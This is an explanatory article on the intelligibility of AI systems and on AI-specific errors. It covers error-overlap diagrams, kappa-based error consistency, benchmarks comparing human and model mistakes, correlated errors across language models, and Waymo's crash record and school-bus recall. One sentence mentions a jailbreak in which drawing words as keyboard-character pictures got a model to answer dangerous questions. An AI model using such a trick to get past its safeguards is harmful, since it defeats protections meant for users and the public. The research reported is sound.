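# Intelligibility of AI systems and the trade-off between fewer errors and new kinds of error

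## What do "intelligible" and "AI-specific error" mean?

In work on artificial intelligence (AI), intelligibility is the degree to which a user can predict how a change in the input would change a system's output, and can correct the system. Intelligibility became more urgent as organisations began to use software that learns from data, and that people find hard to follow, for tasks such as credit scoring, bail decisions and driving. One argument for it is based on AI-specific errors, which are the kinds of mistake a competent person would not make. An AI system can make such errors even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than the people it replaces.

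### The error diagram

Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, computer scientists at the University of Washington, illustrate AI-specific error with two overlapping shapes in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). A dashed blue outline encloses the mistakes humans can make, and a smaller red shape encloses the AI's mistakes. The red shape's smaller size represents a net reduction in errors. Part of the red shape falls outside the blue outline, and Weld and Bansal shade that part grey and label it "AI-specific error".

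They drew it for an argument about legal liability, one of several reasons they give for wanting intelligible systems. A self-driving car might cause fewer accidents than human drivers but still cause some that nobody would expect of a human driver. To decide who is liable for those, an auditor has to understand how the model reached its decision. The shapes are schematic and not based on measurements. *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), a computing magazine, published the article as a review in June 2019.

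Zachary Lipton made much the same point two years before the drawing, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He observed that people who hand control to a model may care about "for which examples it is right" as well as how often it is right. If the model errs only where humans also err, handing over control is not expected to make outcomes worse. If it errs on inputs that humans classify correctly, there may always be some advantage in keeping a human supervisor.

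To illustrate the diagram, suppose a person and an AI system each decide the same 1,000 cases. The person gets 100 wrong and the AI gets 60 wrong, including 35 that both get wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| **Person wrong** | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

If the AI takes over from the person, 65 errors disappear, 35 remain and 25 new ones appear, for a net reduction of 40.

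That net gain depends only on the two totals (100 − 60 = 40), whatever the overlap. With these totals, the number of shared errors could be anywhere from 0 to 60, so the number of new errors could be anywhere from 60 down to 0. The two accuracy figures, 90% for the person and 94% for the AI, therefore do not determine the quantity that the grey region represents.

### Errors on different cases and errors of a different kind

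Weld and Bansal use their dashed outline to represent two different sets. When they compare its size with that of the red shape, it represents the number of errors people actually make. When they describe the grey region as mistakes a human would never make, the outline represents everything people could get wrong. The 25 cases in the table therefore do not necessarily correspond to the grey region. The two sets give two senses of "AI-specific". An AI's error is AI-specific at the *case level* if this particular person got the case right, and at the *kind level* if no competent person would err in that way.

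An AI can make errors on different cases than a person does without making a different kind of error. If a more careful colleague took the AI's place and also made 60 errors, 35 of them shared with the first person, the table would stay the same. The colleague would make 25 errors that the first person avoided, but these would still be human errors.

Real data show the same thing. Researchers at Google built a test from elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and chose tasks on which a failure by a leading model would look absurd. For Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, four people attempted each of the 136 questions from which the final test grew. They gave 494 correct answers out of 544, or 90.8%, and a reviewer put all 50 misses down to the person and none to the question. Those misses fell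 on 50 different questions, one on each. So on more than a third of the questions, a model's failure would count as the AI's alone in a comparison with three of the four people and as a shared error in a comparison with the fourth. (The figure of 90.8% flatters people somewhat, because the researchers had already dropped every question that fewer than three of the four could solve. Before that step it was 80.3%.)

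A mistake that looks mechanical can be a common human one. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected from models, the model had answered the familiar version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. One of the questions they tried on people was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered it with the name of a real treaty.

The inference fails in the other direction too, because kind-level errors can also fall inside the overlap, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose a photograph shows a Siberian husky, and the person calls it a malamute while the AI calls it a Persian cat. Both are wrong, so the case counts among the 35 shared errors, but only the malamute answer is a mistake that a competent person might make.

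### What each sort of evidence can measure

A case-by-case record of right and wrong answers gives information only at the case level. This limit applies to error consistency, which measures how much more often two decision-makers are both right or both wrong on the same cases than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the measure in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with image classifiers. They score each answer as correct or incorrect and ignore which wrong answer was given.

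To find out what kind of errors an observer makes, researchers have to look at the wrong answers themselves. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that do this, alongside error consistency. Misclassification agreement is the rate at which two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. Class-level error divergence compares which categories each observer confuses with which. It does not require the observers to have seen the same images, so it gives no information about individual cases. The measures can disagree. On images with strongly reduced contrast, people and models tended to fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers, much as in the husky example. Xu and colleagues also insist on a human baseline, because low agreement between people and a model does not indicate alien behaviour when people do not agree with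 one another.

Another approach is to define the unfamiliar kind of error by rule. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, took a classifier of 37 cat and dog breeds and counted an error as "non-human" if it confused a cat with a dog. Of 4,280 errors on 18,500 test photographs, 1,843 did. The rule is quick to apply and needs no subjective judgement, but it relies on an assumption about which errors people make, and nobody was asked to check it. In their medical data, the rule counts errors that confuse benign with malignant cases. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that humans make some of these errors too, and say that their target is harmful errors. In medicine, then, the rule identifies dangerous errors, which may or may not be unfamiliar ones.

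People and models can fail on different problems yet make similar kinds of mistake. The clearest sign of this is a study that measured both on one set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that people and language models tend to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, against 0.49 to 0.82 between one model configuration and another. They then reconstructed the mistaken rule behind each error as a short computer program, where they could, and tested whether a statistical classifier could tell from the program whether a person or a model had made the error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is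 perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for model configurations less accurate than people. For configurations more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which is not reliably better than guessing. People and models also had the same most common mistake, which was tying the answer to the wrong feature, for instance recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule was to recolour the rarest.

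So the better models failed on different puzzles in rather similar ways. This result is limited because the programs reproduce only about half of the errors and the classifiers compared people and models on 56 puzzles. The classifiers also worked from coarse descriptions of the programs, so they may have missed finer differences.

None of these methods can fully establish the kind-level claim, because "no competent person would" applies to every competent person. One person who makes the mistake refutes the claim, while a few who avoid it provide little support. If 53% of people would get a question wrong, four people picked at random would all get it right about one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more by the same standard takes about 300 people, all answering correctly. In practice, "AI-specific" at the kind level usually means "very rare among the people we asked".

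It also matters who those people are. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says that the reported human error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was 5.1% for years. A more careful study later found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller, and the textbook doubts whether "human accuracy" is a single well-defined quantity. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025), three people judged whether each of 543 pairs of photographs showed the same person. On the pairs that the automated systems got wrong, the three agreed with one another no better than chance, so there was no single answer that "a person" would have given. In 126 of their 363 errors, the systems declared two different faces to be the same person. People also made this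 error, but rarely.

### What makes a model intelligible

People often anticipate a colleague's mistakes by thinking of their own, but this habit fails with AI systems. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on the abilities that AI lacks, argues that current systems are missing some of the processes behind human performance, so people's intuitions about how a system's behaviour will carry over from one task to the next are very inaccurate. Users therefore need another way to predict what the system will do, and that requires understanding a trained model.

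A *trained model* is a mathematical function whose settings, called parameters, are learned from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software. The breed classifier, for example, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs 37 probabilities, one per breed. Its answer is the breed with the highest probability. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the correct breed on several thousand labelled photographs. The penalty for a mistake depends only on how much probability the correct breed received. Mistaking a Siamese for a beagle is therefore penalized no more than mistaking it for another cat, so this procedure does not steer the model away from errors that people would find bizarre.

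Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature (one of the model's inputs, such as a patient's age) will change the output, and can reliably alter how the output responds. They offer this definition as an improvement on simulatability, the degree to which a person can predict a model's output for a given input. Lipton's stricter version of simulatability requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time.

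Weld and Bansal note that anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. In their example, a simple model judges whether a film review is favourable by adding up a weight for each word, with thousands of words in its list. Say a review scores +0.8, which counts as favourable, and the word "superb" contributes +1.1. The user can see from that weight and the score that without "superb" the review would score −0.3 and be judged unfavourable. To predict the verdict on a new review, the user would have to look up and add the weights of all its words. If the model has learned a negative weight for an actor's name, the user can also set that weight to zero, which is the control half of the definition.

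Experiments can test the two abilities separately. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict a model's outputs, sometimes for new inputs and sometimes for edited versions of inputs whose outputs they had already seen. One type of explanation, which points to a similar known case, raised accuracy on the edited inputs by about 9.5 percentage points but had no measurable effect on accuracy for new ones. With so few students, the margin of error was nearly as large as the gain, so this is only weak evidence that the abilities differ in practice.

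An *inherently intelligible model* is simple enough in form for a user to read directly. A short list of if-then rules qualifies, and so does a generalised additive model, which has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here y is the output (a risk score, say), β₀ is a constant, and each function f turns one feature x into a contribution that a user can plot as a curve. To answer a what-if question about age, the user reads along the age curve. A model's form doesn't guarantee that it is intelligible, though. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The features must also mean something to the reader, which a single pixel does not.

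An *opaque model* is one whose workings its users cannot follow, either because the model is secret or because it is too complex. A company may sell access to a model's answers without revealing the model itself. Or users may have every parameter and still be unable to make sense of them, as with a large neural network that combines millions of inputs. Disclosing a secret model would let users follow it if it is simple, but would not help if it is too complex to understand.

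A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. It might highlight the part of a photograph that most influenced the decision, or it might be a chatbot's stated reasons for its answer. Lipton notes that people also explain themselves this way, without revealing how their brains work. Such an account is usually simpler than the process it describes, which raises the question of its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced the output. A more faithful explanation can be less useful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a printout of all the model's parameters, which is perfectly faithful, though hardly anyone could use it to predict a single output.

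## Do AI systems make mistakes that people would not make?

Most people can guess where other people will go wrong. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security specialist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that human errors tend to come at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster by topic and increase with tiredness. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well answer "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are different. They say a model's errors fall evenly across topics, so it might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It also expresses as much confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

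Their essay gives examples but no measurements, so these claims need testing. Researchers have since measured much of what it describes in language models. The work on image classifiers goes back further.

### Do people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures?

The best-known early evidence came from adversarial images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2013), showed that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. No competent person would make that mistake, so this kind of error is specific to AI. But someone has to construct the change on purpose, so these images are poor evidence about errors in ordinary use. Later work also weakened the contrast with people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to fool several classifiers at once also influenced people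 who saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

Other researchers took pictures that nobody had tuned against a particular classifier, and asked whether people and classifiers fail on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues calculate error consistency with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases.

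In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person and the AI are both right on 875 and both wrong on 35, so observed agreement is 0.910. Expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852. Kappa is therefore 0.058 / 0.148, or about 0.39. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 cases instead of 35.

The two accuracies also limit how high kappa can go. If the person had also missed all 60 cases that the AI got wrong, the AI would have introduced no new errors. Kappa would still be only 0.73, because the person would have made 40 errors that the AI avoided. A kappa below 1 therefore doesn't prove that an AI makes errors that a person would not.

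Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which ten people each saw 1,280 pictures for a fifth of a second. Every picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and the viewer had to choose among 16 categories. Kappa averaged 0.331 between one person and another, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks therefore tended to misclassify the same pictures, which were mostly different from the ones people misclassified. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not match people's errors more closely on these pictures or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes.

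Those pictures are unusual, and the networks were often less accurate than people on them. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used 10,000 small, undistorted pictures of animals and vehicles, each with three labels from paid online workers. The 13 classifiers tested had learned from human labels of the same kind, but all were more accurate (84.5% to 90.0%) than the workers (about 82%).

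The errors still differed. One classifier was right on 85.0% of the pictures and one set of human labels on 81.9%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8%. Those figures give a kappa of about 0.10, compared with about 0.56 for that classifier and the other classifier that complemented it best. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the classifiers on different people's labels or built them on different network designs. The difference was also useful in practice, because using a person's answers in place of a classifier's least confident ones raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while help from a second classifier raised it by 1.1 to 2.4.

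A low kappa here doesn't mean the classifiers' errors were strange. A majority vote among the three human labels was right on 91.0% of the pictures, better than any of the classifiers, so many of the human errors were probably one person's slip. There is no reason for a slip to coincide with anyone else's error.

Xu and colleagues addressed a further problem, that how closely a model resembles people depends on how hard the pictures are. They used a public collection of pictures distorted by, for example, blurring, added noise or reduced contrast, with answers from four people for each of 65 combinations of type and strength of distortion. Because blur and noise have no common unit, they scored each combination by how far it lowered human accuracy compared with undistorted pictures. The scores fell into four groups, roughly corresponding to clear, mildly distorted, heavily distorted and unrecognisable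 pictures. Xu and colleagues left the unrecognisable pictures out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing.

They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. A model that resembled people as closely as people resemble each other would score 1, and no model came near that. The ranking of the three main types depended on the distortion:

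- *Convolutional networks*, which build up a picture from small local patterns, were closer to people than vision transformers on mildly distorted pictures. On heavy blur and noise their error consistency with people fell almost to zero.
- *Vision transformers*, which cut a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, were closer to people than convolutional networks on heavily distorted pictures.
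- *Vision-language models*, which learn from pictures paired with text, were in the leading group at both levels.

(The paper's introduction swaps the first two results, but its statistical tests and abstract support the order given here.) Vision transformers are typically more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, so their poor results under mild distortion are another case of higher accuracy without more human-like errors. The study can't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training.

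### Easy questions that language models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues' test of elementary tasks, provides the most detailed recent evidence on language models. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. A little more than half of the questions include an image.

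Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these runs Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it attempted each question in a family four times. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but 80.5% to 92.4% on all 16. Results for five of the 18 show how the two scores diverge:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
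|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

Refusals on safety grounds count as failures, which costs Claude Opus 5.5 about four points in the second column.

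Nearly every model solved at least one question in nearly every family, so lack of ability explains few of these failures. The errors also cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 tries right 92.4% of the time because its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. If each try had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

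These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had got wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four runs, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. Such a test can show that AI-specific errors exist in individual cases and where in the set they occur, but it can't show what share of all errors they make up. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most models weren't tested on questions chosen for their own failures.

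About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning before answering did little to reduce visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score on all 16 tries dropped by 42 points on maths and symbols but by only 3 on vision.

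A person could also make many of these mistakes, such as counting eleven keys instead of twelve. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. (A language model sorted the errors, and a second one classified 32% as near misses.) The models repeatedly had trouble with objects that partly hide one another, such as keys bunched on a ring. But the smaller models sometimes worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer, which is harder to imagine a person doing.

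People and models also found different subjects hard. Across 19 categories of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. This correlation needs careful interpretation because the human figures come from all 315 candidate original questions and the model figures from only the 136 that survived the checks. Only the order of the categories is therefore comparable. The people also worked without calculators or any other tools.

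The reversal may be limited to questions that researchers picked to make models fail. On the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, human and model success had a weak positive correlation. The correlation can be stronger on ordinary exams. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that questions can have a similar order of difficulty for models and people, though how similar varies widely between subjects and tests.

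### Are the errors scattered, and do they come without warning?

Nearly every model in the exam is much more likely to err on visual tasks than on symbolic ones, which does not fit the claim that errors fall evenly across topics. A user who knows this pattern can predict a good deal about where a model will err, even though the pattern differs from the human one.

Within a topic, the evidence better supports Schneier and Sanders's claim. A person who can't answer one of four nearly identical questions will probably struggle with the others too. For the 12 best models, failing one question in such a family only weakly predicted failing the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon got whole families right 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions had been unrelated. When one of these models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one question and got the other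 three right on every run. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer the variants, so the contrast with people rests on common sense, not measurement.

In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, a study at the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) had five language models produce catalogue records from scans of 87 old dissertations. For the first dissertation, they gave GPT-4.1 the same title page and instructions three times, changing only the file format of the record. It dated the work correctly to 1759 in two formats, but to 1770 in the third. The third record also included links to the Library of Congress that looked right but led nowhere or to the wrong entry. One of the other two gave the height of the volume as 22 cm, although the scan had no scale. Arana-Catania and Jefferies conclude that human errors are often systematic, whereas these varied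 from record to record and were therefore harder to check for. They did not collect errors from human cataloguers for comparison, and the models they used are now well behind the best.

Models also seem to lack the good and bad spells that people have. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none when each answer was drawn independently. Groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. The test detects only variation between runs, so it would miss a topic that a model gets wrong every time.

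The second claim, that errors come without signs of ignorance, had strong support when Schneier and Sanders wrote. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of language models. Early versions often avoided questions, while the larger and more heavily trained ones tended to give plausible wrong answers. None of the models had a range of easy tasks where users could trust it to make no mistakes.

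Today's best models are far more accurate on easy tasks. A single-try score of 98% on questions selected for failure suggests a much lower error rate on ordinary ones. But models still make errors at every level of difficulty, even the easiest, and they seldom decline to answer. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, models avoided giving a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Milder signs of doubt were more common and varied by company. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unknown whether a hedge is a useful warning.

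The probability that an image classifier gives to its answer can warn a user that the answer may be wrong, although the user has to look for it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose steeply with this probability, which is why handing the cases with the lowest probabilities to a person worked. The claim that AI systems give no sign of ignorance is therefore false for classifiers of this sort. It holds in a weaker form for language models, because their answers rarely include an outright admission of ignorance and the models differ in how often their answers contain expressions of doubt.

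### Mistakes that models share with people

Schneier and Sanders give several examples of errors that seem peculiar to machines but are also common in people. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly alter a language model's answer, and pollsters know that the same is true of people. Models favour familiar names over rare ones, perhaps much as people rely on whatever comes to mind first. Some models also recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people often do. Schneier and Sanders contrast these errors with a trick that no person would fall for, in which researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

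In experiments reported in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models answered the same everyday problems, some of which differed by a single word. Changing one word was enough to make both groups more or less accurate, even though the two versions seemed to require the same understanding of the situation. A person who gets one version right may therefore get the other wrong, which weakens the idea that only machines are inconsistent on near-identical questions.

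LeGris and colleagues found that people and AI models both tended to oversimplify the rules of grid puzzles. The programs reconstructed from wrong answers were shorter than those for the correct rules, even after correcting for the method's bias towards short programs. The remaining difference was about 14 percentage points for people and 12 to 29 for the models, with the most accurate model simplifying least. Both groups also settled on rules that fitted only some of the worked examples. Models more often added needless arithmetic (10% to 16% of their errors, against about 5% for people), while people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring.

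Some pictures mislead both people and AI models. Xu and colleagues found that when people misread a mildly distorted picture, they often chose the same wrong label, and the models made some of the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that the pictures people took longest to label, or disagreed about most, were also harder for classifiers. However, pictures that were hard for classifiers were only slightly harder for people. How hard people find a picture therefore partly predicts whether a classifier will get it wrong, but it doesn't identify the pictures that are hard only for classifiers.

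People also make mistakes on tasks that seem too simple for anyone to get wrong, including candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one. If a chatbot did that, people would probably see it as a typical machine error.

### Mistakes that models share with one another

AI models' errors are less independent than those of people, who will often get a case right when a colleague gets it wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from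 the same company or of similar size agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

This matters wherever one model is supposed to make up for another's failures. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. They also simulated 20 employers who each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Not all of these rejections were errors, since any sensible ranking would place weak applicants low every time.

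AI models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made no real difference to the result.

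Agreement between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on about 2%. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems. The 5.2% figure is rough because the count is small, and any mistake in the answer key would inflate it.

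The format of a test can make such figures too high or too low. Ali found that, after overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for particular answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. Shared habits like this could make models appear to hold the same false beliefs. But multiple choice can also hide failures that all the models share, since one model among dozens may guess correctly. When Chen gave the models a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, 12.7% of the questions were missed by every model.

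Failures on easy questions are also less random than they look, because different models share errors. In one family of spatial puzzles from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three questions in the family had 11 failures between them. The people who checked the difficult variant noticed nothing unusual about it, so human intuition would not have identified it as difficult, but testing almost any other model would have.

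## Can a system with fewer errors still be the worse choice?

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI made 60 errors and the person made 100, but 25 of the AI's errors were in cases the person got right. Whether the AI's lower total makes it the better choice depends on what those new errors do and whom they affect. Driverless cars are a good test because they have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, and US regulators require their operators to report crashes and safety defects.

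### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

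| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| **An airbag in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| **Any reported injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes.)

The human figures come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of these go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't adjust the other two rows this way, which probably favours human drivers. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method and the results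 for the first 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached similar results. The researchers read the descriptions that operators file after each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles up to the end of 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The overall results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is not fully independent, because the operators write the descriptions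 and Waymo supplies the mileage.

Critics mostly question how widely these results apply. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' association wants claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently. The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths separately.

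Driverless cars often travel empty, which also complicates the comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was aboard in about half of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a fixed level of severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. For driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, however, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

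Waymo's cars have almost eliminated some typical human crashes. They had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 54. At intersections they had 12 crashes instead of 241. The smallest reduction among the main types was in front-to-rear collisions, with 34 instead of 57. Jang's comparison, which covers all US operators, also found that crashes involving a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But these categories come from human crashes, so an unfamiliar kind of crash would go into the nearest existing category. The statistics can show which human errors have disappeared, but finding new kinds of error requires looking at individual failures.

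### The failures behind the recalls

US drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In one case in Austin, a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of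 12 citations and no collisions.

Waymo corrected the software in every car by 17 November 2025 and believed that the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reported that Austin's schools had recorded five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the known violations had happened after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

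Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks school bus drivers to count these passes on one day each year. In 2024, about 98,000 bus drivers counted more than 66,000 illegal passes, and the association used that count to estimate over 45 million in a school year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which works out to roughly 14 illegal passes per million miles.

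Waymo's 12 citations came from seven weeks in which its cars drove about two million miles a week, a figure NHTSA gave when it first investigated. That is less than one citation per million miles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the human one, because many violations never lead to a citation, while a bus driver can count every pass. But to match the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had to commit about 17 violations for every citation. The comparison is too rough to prove that they did better than people, but it gives no reason to think they did worse.

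NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a morning in January 2026 when a Waymo car and several human drivers passed the same bus. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant made the decisive mistake by answering no. Four other cars had already passed the bus by then, and the Waymo then passed it too, followed by the car behind it.

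Passing a stopped bus is therefore a familiar error in its result, but the cause Waymo described in its recall is much less familiar. People who pass a bus have usually failed to notice it or don't want to wait, whereas the software detected the bus, stopped for it and then drove on to get out of its way. The error also spread in an unfamiliar way, because one software release put it into some 3,000 cars. NHTSA reasoned in October 2025 that, given how far the fleet had driven, a single known incident probably meant there had been others, which nobody could infer from one human driver's mistake.

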